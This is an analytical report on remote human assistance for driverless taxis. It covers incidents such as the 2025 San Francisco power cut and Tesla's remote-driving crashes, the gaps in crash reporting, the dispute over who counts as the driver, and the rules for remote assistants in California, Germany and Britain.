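On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Photographs showed Waymo cars standing in junctions and traffic lanes, some blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Smith suggested three possible explanations. The mobile network may have failed along with the power. The remote agents may have responded, but with answers the cars would not accept. Or the system for sorting and assigning requests may have broken down under the load.

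Waymo's later statements point to the queue. In its filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo gives this sequence:

- From about noon, some traffic lights were out, but the cars had no notable trouble with them.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began to send cars back to its depots because its own facilities were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests to confirm that it was safe to cross dark junctions rose far above their usual level, and agents took longer to answer.
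- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and hurried to park or recall the cars.

The surge therefore came five hours after the first lights failed. Waymo doesn't explain the timing. The sun set at about 5 p.m. that day, and darkness may have made it harder for the cars to recognise an unlit signal.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops. The regulator counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the vehicle can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The rest, at most 63, ended when someone retrieved the car manually. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders moved.

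The filing doesn't give the number of requests or how long agents took to answer them. It also omits how long the cars stood still, which the regulator had asked about. The number of stops is a poor substitute for these figures. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, and that it can't always tell whether remote help was necessary, so some of the 1,593 may have had nothing to do with a dark traffic light.

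A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of agents does not fully explain the backlog. In a blog post that Smith quotes, Waymo stated that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had prompted a question that took 30 seconds to answer, the 70 agents that Waymo reported having on duty two months later could have answered all 7,000 in 50 minutes. Those agents also serve other cities, and the 7,000 leaves out repeated questions and cars that never got across. Even so, the backlog probably had other causes, such as requests bunched into a short period, answers that took minutes, or too few agents qualified to give them. This is consistent with Smith's suspicion about how companies sort and assign requests.

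The order of the answers may also have mattered. If one robotaxi is blocking three others, answering it may free all four, while answering the others achieves nothing until it moves. Smith warns that a system that treats each vehicle separately will struggle to clear such a jam.

The requests were part of the problem, since the cars already had a rule for dark signals and many sent requests only to confirm it. One of Waymo's two main fixes lets staff mark a whole region as having a power cut, and the cars there use that information and send fewer requests. The mark is in effect one hint for hundreds of vehicles, and it suits requests that share a cause because they also share an answer. A remote driver can't help a whole district at once. But a mistaken mark could mislead every car in the region, while a mistaken answer from an agent misleads only one.

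The other fix is an alert when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly increase. On 20 December, about 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension of service. An alert could shorten that time, but it would not add any agents.

### Incidents where the part of remote staff is unclear

News reports often treat stranded robotaxis as failures of remote assistance, sometimes on thin evidence. During a mass shooting in Austin in 2026, a Waymo trying to make a U-turn stopped across the road and blocked an ambulance. According to Axios's account of a bystander's video, a police officer scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo's specialists, got into the driver's seat about 30 seconds later, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automation and drive the car into a garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance crew looked for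 another route, and police reported no serious consequences.

Remote staff helped the officer take over and end the blockage, but their part in causing it is unclear. Axios doesn't report whether the car had requested help before the officer arrived, or whether an agent had answered. The car might never have sent a request, been waiting in a queue, or rejected a suggestion because people and vehicles were moving around it, and each of these problems would need a different repair.

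The incident still gives a useful indication of how long a takeover can take. The officer cleared the road roughly a minute and a half after scanning the code, and he was already standing beside the car. A remote driver would not have had to walk or open a door, but would have had to connect, understand a chaotic scene through cameras and finish a U-turn among pedestrians.

ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026. Waymo cited heavy traffic, unplanned road closures, and batteries that ran down while cars idled, according to 箫雨's Chinese-language report, *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应：拥堵干扰正常运营* (2026). Roadside crews arranged the towing. Neither a hint nor a remote driver can move a car with an empty battery, and Waymo's account describes no role for remote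 agents in the jam.

According to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, the recalls of November 2026 cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, some of which had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, treats both problems as weaknesses in how the software interprets people and unusual road layouts, and does not mention remote staff. A car should request help in these situations, so it would be useful to know whether any of them did.

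### How the failures compare

| Incident | Type of help | What failed | What limited the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo at cones, 2021 | Hint | Person; refusal check unclear | Roadside crew | Car stuck |
| Waymo at red light, January 2024 | Hint | Person, then refusal check | Automatic braking | Moped rider fell |
| Waymo at school bus, January 2026 | Hint | Person, then refusal check | Nothing known | Illegal pass, no crash |
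| Tesla and fence, July 2025 | Takeover | Person | Low speed | Minor injuries |
| Tesla and barricade, January 2026 | Takeover | Person | Low speed | Scraped wing and tyre |
| Tesla and tree stump, May 2026 | Takeover | Person, or the camera view | Low speed | Minor damage |
| Waymo power cut, December 2025 | Hint | Too many requests, then the queue | Most cars drove on after a delay | Blocked junctions |
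| Waymo at shooting scene, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Police officer drove the car | Ambulance looked for another route |

People made different kinds of mistakes under the two designs. The two dangerous hints came from misreading a signal, and the vehicle then drove competently through a place it should not have entered. In the takeovers, the operators knew roughly where they wanted the car to go but hit something on the way. The vehicle's own sensors are better at preventing these collisions than at catching a misread signal, but takeover uses the sensors less than hints do.

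Direct takeover would not have solved the problem at the school bus. A remote driver who believed that the bus had no active signals would also have driven past it, with no refusal check. Continuous driving would have given that person a few more seconds to notice the stop arms, which is a small advantage.

None of the eight cases shows a failed connection. This may be because companies have made their networks reliable, or because a vehicle that loses its connection and parks safely leaves no public record. Everything else in the table may also be skewed by which incidents become public.

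### What gets into the records

The main public records are the crash reports that companies must file under a 2021 federal order on automated vehicles. These reports cover mistakes made during takeovers much better than they cover bad hints. A company has to file a report if a remote driver misjudges a distance and hits a fence, but there is usually no crash to report when a remote agent misreads a sign and causes a traffic violation or a blocked lane.

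The Waymo cases show that whether a remote agent's mistake gets recorded depends heavily on chance. The red-light incident entered the federal database only because a passenger told Waymo that the moped might be damaged. If the rider had stayed upright, there would probably be no report, even though the car would have run the same red light on the same bad instruction. The school bus in Austin had several outside cameras, including some that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms. A camera would rarely capture a similar mistake at a temporary "no entry" sign, so public records will tend to make school buses look like a special weakness of remote agents.

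The number of cases can't be compared either, because the fleets differ so much in size. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* cites a tracker that counted about 16 active Tesla robotaxis in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston, when Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles. Relative to fleet size, three takeover crashes among about 26 cars look much worse than two dangerous hints in a fleet more than 100 times as large. Part of that gap may be real, but part comes from the reporting rule, and the rest depends on how often each fleet received help, which neither company publishes.

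Electrek also observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This would be true of any design, however safe, because an intervention that ends without a crash doesn't produce a crash report. Similarly, if Waymo's crash reports don't mention remote agents, that doesn't show that the agents never contribute to crashes.

Even when a company files a report, the form may not show the part a person played. Waymo's report on the red light lists no operator, and its narrative does not mention the remote worker. Tesla's form for the barricade crash also gives the operator type as "None", although its narrative describes a remote operator driving into the barricade. The Houston crash was the first that Tesla coded as remote operation, so a researcher who searched that field for remote operators would have found only one of the three crashes. Both of Tesla's 2026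 forms also record the automated driving system as engaged, so anyone counting crashes by that field would attribute the remote driver's actions to the software.

The narratives that could have corrected these errors were not available until May 2026. According to Electrek, Tesla was the only company in the federal scheme that withheld all its narratives as confidential business information. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) was still describing the redactions in February. For the first ten months after the fence crash, the public could learn that a Tesla had hit something at 8 mph but not that a person had been driving it remotely. The full set of 17 narratives also helped Tesla, since many of them describe other drivers running into a stationary robotaxi.

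Reports can also arrive late. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's crash reporting because of delays. Tesla attributed them to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had since fixed. The audit covers whether any reports are still missing and whether the filed reports are complete. In a follow-up letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to explain the delay for each crash it should have reported within a day. A recent fall in a company's crash count may therefore mean only that the reports have not come in yet.

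Waymo has been more open about its crashes but tries to keep other data confidential. It first claimed that the number of stops during the power cut was confidential, then released it voluntarily while reserving the right to withhold the same figure from its regular quarterly reports. The number became public because the outage affected a large part of a city and a regulator asked about it. Nobody outside the company and its regulators learns how many cars wait two minutes or more for help on an ordinary day.

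Incident records rarely show successful rescues, but one appears in a federal crash investigation. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but struck a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The agent had no reported part in the collision, and the directions worked as intended. Agents may give this kind of help thousands of times a day, but the federal record describes this case only because investigators were already examining the crash.

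The same gap makes it hard to estimate how many bad hints go unseen. The earlier illustration gave about 40 unsafe acts a week from hints, but the cases above include only two such acts by Waymo's cars, two years apart. Either the true rate is far lower than in the illustration or nearly all unsafe acts go unrecorded, and the public evidence is consistent with both explanations.

Failures are least visible when a vehicle needs help but doesn't request it. Templeton describes a Cruise robotaxi that ran over a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. He attributes what happened next to the software, which misclassified the collision as her hitting the side of the car, so the robotaxi pulled over and dragged her underneath. Better answers and shorter queues can't help when the software is so confident in a wrong classification that it doesn't send a request.

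Incident reports rarely distinguish this failure from the others. If a Waymo drives into a closed freeway lane and the report doesn't mention remote staff, the car may never have requested help, may have requested it but moved before anyone replied, or may have followed a wrong answer that the company left out of its report, as happened with the red light. All three cases would look the same from the roadside, and only the company's log of requests and replies could be used to tell them apart.

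## Who counts as the driver, and what can be audited

A company's log may show where a failure began, but responsibility also depends on what the remote person was doing. The person's role is fairly clear in a direct takeover, because someone who steers and brakes in real time is driving. The industry holds that the automated driving system (ADS) does all of the driving when the person gives a contextual hint, but critics reply that some hints are driving decisions.

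### The industry's best practice

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group run by an affiliate of SAE International, published a best practice on remote assistance in 2023. Aurora, a member, told Senator Markey that it led the work because the industry needed guidance that separated assistance from remote control. In Aurora's summary, a remote assistant can't perform safety-critical functions such as the dynamic driving task. The ADS is responsible for the manoeuvre and "exclusively determines how to safely execute the suggestion".

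AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes remote assistance in three steps. The vehicle collects sensor data, a defined type of event triggers a request, and the assistant responds. In one example, construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The vehicle requests confirmation, the assistant checks the camera images and confirms that it can proceed, and the vehicle follows the lines. The assistant has no duty to notice dangers and intervene, so the best practice treats the job as a way to keep the service running.

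If the ADS is legally responsible for every manoeuvre, including one that follows bad advice, anyone hurt in a crash doesn't have to prove how much of the mistake was the assistant's. But software can't pay damages, so the law still has to specify which company is liable.

The shoulder example also shows a weakness in the position. The vehicle sends its request because it can't determine whether it may use the shoulder. If the assistant misreads the temporary lines, the vehicle could drive into a part of the site where people are working.

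### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for more than 25 years, at first welcomed the best practice. He told AutoVision News that it was "useful and timely" and that it left the vehicle fully responsible for safe operation. He said frequent requests for help might make a fleet expensive but were not a safety concern. He saw the danger in a confused vehicle that didn't request help.

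Koopman was much more critical after a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo through a red light in January 2024. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, he calls the safety case for this kind of help "fundamentally broken". He lists decisions an assistant might make, such as whether a shape in the road is a person or a trick of the light, when to enter a one-lane bridge, and whether a car can safely move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. In his view, what matters is whether the assistant's decision can hurt someone, not whether the assistant has a steering wheel.

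Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, applies this to the red light, which he says the assistant had told the car was green. Whoever decides to run a red light is usually considered the driver, so he asks what the assistant was doing, if not driving. He concludes that anyone whose input is the proximate, or sufficiently direct, cause of a crash is in some sense a driver.

That definition is too broad because it would also cover a road worker who waves a car into the path of a lorry. The worker's input causes the crash, but nobody would call the worker the car's driver. Under a better, narrower definition, the assistant is part of the system that drives because the company pays the assistant to answer and builds the car to act on the answer.

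Koopman's later comments differ from his earlier ones more on danger than on liability. He still wants the manufacturer to be liable for negligent driving while the computer is engaged, and he counts accepting bad advice as the computer's fault. He no longer accepts that assistants have no part in safety. He also worries that nobody will be accountable. Oklahoma law, he writes, makes the ADS responsible for running a red light. If an assistant in another country caused a death there by giving a wrong answer, he argues, there might be no person or company to hold responsible.

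He warns just as strongly against blaming assistants. A "moral crumple zone" is a job in which a person's main function is to take the blame when a machine fails. To avoid creating one, he would make the manufacturer primarily responsible unless a remote driver has full control through a steering wheel and pedals.

The companies' main reply is that the vehicle checks what it receives. Zoox wrote to Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality, even if the person giving it had been looking at out-of-date images. A reader who responded to Koopman's article argued more precisely that an operator might override a car's ordinary driving rules, but the car should keep its collision-avoidance rules and brake hard for a pedestrian whatever the operator has told it. This reply works well for pedestrians but poorly for signs and signals, as the red-light and school-bus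 cases showed.

Some companies also used the definition of assistance to avoid a factual question. Markey asked for every crash or near miss that remote help, including advice, had contributed to. Motional replied that there had been none. Aurora and May Mobility replied that their staff don't drive the vehicles.

### One dark traffic light

We can test both positions on the dark traffic lights in Waymo's filing about the San Francisco power cut. When a car reaches a dark light, it may ask an assistant to verify that it is "safe and appropriate" to proceed. Suppose the light is working and red, but low sun makes it look dark on camera, and the assistant answers yes.

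The car stops, looks and then enters the junction. Drivers on the other road have a green light, so they don't stop. If a van is visibly approaching, the car should wait for it, and the industry's position is sound. But if a parked lorry hides the van until it is two seconds away (27 metres at 30 mph), the car may already be in its path. The assistant's answer removed the protection that a red light gives against this.

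One way to judge the assistant's part is to ask what the car would have done if the assistant had given a different answer. If the car would have crossed anyway under its four-way-stop rule, the answer made no difference. If it would have waited after a "no", the assistant decided whether it crossed and the ADS decided how. The AVSC wording describes the ADS's role in that case accurately, but it doesn't show that the assistant's work has no bearing on safety.

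In this example, Koopman is right that a hint can be a safety-critical decision, and the industry is right that the assistant does not control the car. The manufacturer should still be accountable to the victim because it chose to let one person's reply settle the matter. Koopman's preferred rule would have the same result. In practice, Koopman and the industry disagree about how carefully companies must select, train and record the people who give the answers.

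### The TÜV SÜD audit

In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance programme. TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case, the structured argument, backed by evidence, that its cars are safe enough to drive without a person on board. The two audits took several months.

The auditors evaluated how Waymo trains its remote assistance agents and how the programme works in practice, and spent several days at a site watching operations. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, they also covered cybersecurity and considered whether the agents' activities counted as assistance or as remote driving. They confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices follow the AVSC best practice. Waymo believes it is the first company to undergo such an audit.

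Waymo doesn't state who commissioned or paid for the audit. Its chief safety officer calls it a fundamental part of "our safety strategy", so Waymo presumably ordered it. That is normal in certification and doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to want the auditors' own findings, and the announcement gives only their conclusion.

The audit is useful evidence that outsiders watched the agents work and agreed that the agents don't drive the cars, but much weaker evidence that the agents' answers are right. Neither of Waymo's accounts gives an error rate, a range of response times or the share of bad suggestions that the cars rejected. An agent can complete every required course and still misread a school bus, as one did two months after the announcement. The best practice used as the audit's standard also defines assistance as work that isn't safety-critical, so an auditor who checks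 for conformity has little reason to find out what happens when an answer is wrong.

Auditors could measure this directly by replaying recorded scenes in simulation, giving the software answers that misstate a sign or signal, and counting how many it refuses. If it refused 300 out of 300, they could be about 95% confident that it would accept fewer than 1% of such answers in similar scenes.

### California

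California has the most detailed American rules covering both designs. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced them on 28 April 2026. A hearing paper from the California Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless vehicles in 2018.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines remote assistants and remote drivers much as SAE International does and sets separate requirements for each. The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends those requirements to vehicles in regular service.

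| | Remote assistant (hints) | Remote driver (takeover) |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A valid driving licence | A licence held for three years, a good driving record and a state permit |
| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No specific duty in the section on assistants | The company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk |
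| Location | No limit in the section on assistants | No limit in the section on drivers |
| Latency | No limit, but the company must give the state average and maximum figures | No limit in the section on drivers |
| Staff records | Who may answer which requests | Who may perform which driving tasks |

A good record means at most one violation point and no at-fault injury crash in those three years, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in the past ten. The rules don't specify which country must have issued an assistant's licence. The rule on reporting latency mentions only assistants, which is odd, because delay matters much more to a remote driver.

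An earlier draft would have required a permit for assistants too. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the department dropped the requirement after comments that assistants don't perform the driving task. The department also considered individual permits a needless burden for companies whose assistants often change jobs. It largely accepted the industry's position, but its own definition of the driving task, like SAE International's, includes classifying objects and events. An assistant does this when deciding whether a school bus has its signals on.

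The rules also require that an assistant be able to immobilise the vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its path, a power that is hard to describe as mere advice. After a crash, a lawyer could reasonably ask why an assistant who was watching didn't use it.

The clearest difference in liability concerns traffic violations. According to Inside Global Tech, police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" since 1 July 2026, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The notice applies when the vehicle is in autonomous mode, so if a car runs a red light because of a wrong hint, the notice goes to the company. These notices should help with a gap in the crash records, because police can issue them even when nobody has been hit.

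A remotely driven car is harder to classify. The California DMV defines autonomous mode as when the ADS performs the driving task, and conventional mode as when a driver in the driver's seat has control. A car that someone steers from an office fits neither definition. But the remote person seems to fit the definition of a driver, which covers anyone who drives the vehicle when it isn't in autonomous mode.

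The wording also affects what the state can count. A "vehicle immobilization" is a stop in a traffic lane after which someone must retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A stop counts if a remote driver moves the car after one minute, but not if the car blocks the lane for 20 minutes and then leaves after receiving a hint. A comparison based on immobilizations would therefore make hints look better than they are.

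Researchers are also losing a source of data. Goodall used the California DMV's disengagement reports to estimate how often vehicles need help, but the DMV has replaced them with reports of failures that stop the ADS from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department found that disengagements revealed little about safety, since test drivers often switch the system off as a precaution. The new reports are probably a better measure of safety, but they cover only cases where a test driver takes over, so they won't show how often driverless cars request hints.

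### Germany, Britain and the federal government

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas. The amendment created a separate legal role, the Technical Supervisor, for a remote person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres but is not its driver. When the vehicle can't continue by itself, it must be able to propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. This requirement covers only danger to people, so a vehicle might still follow an instruction to pass a red light at a junction that looked empty.

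A separate German ordinance has allowed remote driving since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period. It treats the person at the control station as the driver. Remote drivers and Technical Supervisors both need a driving licence, and Technical Supervisors also need a technical qualification. In both cases, the vehicle's keeper is liable to victims regardless of fault. Remote drivers, like other drivers, are also personally liable unless they can show that they were not at fault, but this presumption of fault does not apply to Technical Supervisors.

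The 2021 amendments also require the keeper to store the commands and information sent to the vehicle from outside, along with connection data such as latency and bandwidth, when a supervisor intervenes or there is an accident or near miss. The federal motor transport authority can demand these records.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A vehicle can therefore still count as autonomous if a person occasionally answers its questions, but not if a person steers it or watches constantly, ready to step in. The monitoring condition could disqualify some hint designs, such as Feiler and Diermeyer's prototype, whose operator has to keep watching the marked area.

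The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the vehicle drives, and it requires a licensed operator for journeys with nobody in charge on board. The Act itself sets no latency limit and leaves most details about operators to regulations. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the government to prohibit remote driving from abroad. It also recommended that remote drivers should not be prosecuted for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection. Applying the second recommendation would require a record of when the connection failed.

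In the United States, Senator Markey's office (2026) found that each company decides for itself how much latency is safe. Markey announced a bill in March and also requested a federal investigation, but neither step placed any duty on the companies. The NTSB, which is investigating the school-bus case, can recommend changes but can't order them.

The federal government has regulated remote hints in at least one case. Zoox operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. NHTSA can therefore impose conditions on remote help when a company needs its permission, but a company whose vehicles already meet federal vehicle standards doesn't need this kind of exemption.

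### What a log must hold

To assign fault, an investigator has to reconstruct what information each part of the system had and what it did. Contextual hints and direct takeover require the same five records, but investigators use them to answer different questions in each design.

| Record | What it shows for a hint | What it shows for a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The question or request, with its time and cause | Whether the wording was ambiguous or the request came too late | Whether the vehicle needed a driver and called for one in time |
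| The view shown to the person | Whether a careful person could have answered correctly | Whether the operator could see the obstacle, and how old the image was |
| The answer or commands, with the person's identity | Whether the person misread the scene or selected the wrong item | Whether the operator steered or braked badly |
| The machine's check | What the ADS tested, what it estimated beforehand and why it accepted | Whether collision protection was on, and whether it missed or allowed the command |
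| The control inputs that reached the steering and brakes | Whether the ADS carried out a good answer badly | Whether the vehicle did what the operator commanded, and how late |

In the school-bus case, the NTSB has published the question put to the agent and the agent's answer, but these don't settle who was at fault. If the stop arms were blurred on the agent's screen, the main fault lies with the company's video. If they were clearly visible, the agent made a serious mistake. If the software had estimated with high confidence that the signals were on but dropped that estimate as soon as the agent answered "No", the company's design was also at fault.

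For Tesla's collision with the fence, the most important records are the operator's commands and how old the video was when the operator saw it. An operator who turned the wheel back too late made an error, unless the video was already half a second old. The vehicle and the control station need synchronised clocks, because a half-second mismatch could shift the blame from the network to the operator or vice versa.

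A short recording can miss the question that prompted a hint. The California DMV requires vehicles in regular service to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in autonomous mode, and the data must be kept for three years. People in the Karlsruhe experiment took 28 seconds on average to label an obstacle. If a car crashed ten seconds after receiving such an answer, it would have sent the question 38 seconds before the crash, outside the minimum recording. The rule covers only collisions, so it would not have required any data from the school-bus case to be kept. It also seems to exclude crashes under full remote driving, since the car is not in autonomous mode.

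The companies described their logs to Markey. Aurora links each recorded session to the specialist who handled it. This identifies who answered, but another record is needed to show how long the truck waited before the session opened. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week. May Mobility discards raw data but records its agents' screens. The recordings may be more useful than the raw data for judging a mistake, because they show what the agent saw. The company permanently deletes its logs when their retention periods end but doesn't state how long those periods are.

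None of the seven letters mentions keeping the result of the vehicle's own check, the record an outsider would most need to test the claim that the ADS is responsible for every manoeuvre. An end-to-end network may have no separate check to log. The company would then need to keep the sensor data and the exact software version, so that investigators could rerun the scene with a different answer and see whether the car behaved differently.

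Koopman asks states to require auditable logs of which person took part in each remote interaction. This is a sensible minimum, but a log of only the remote assistant's name and answer would make the assistant easy to blame and omit the role of the company's screen, question and software. Such a log could help create the moral crumple zone he warns about.
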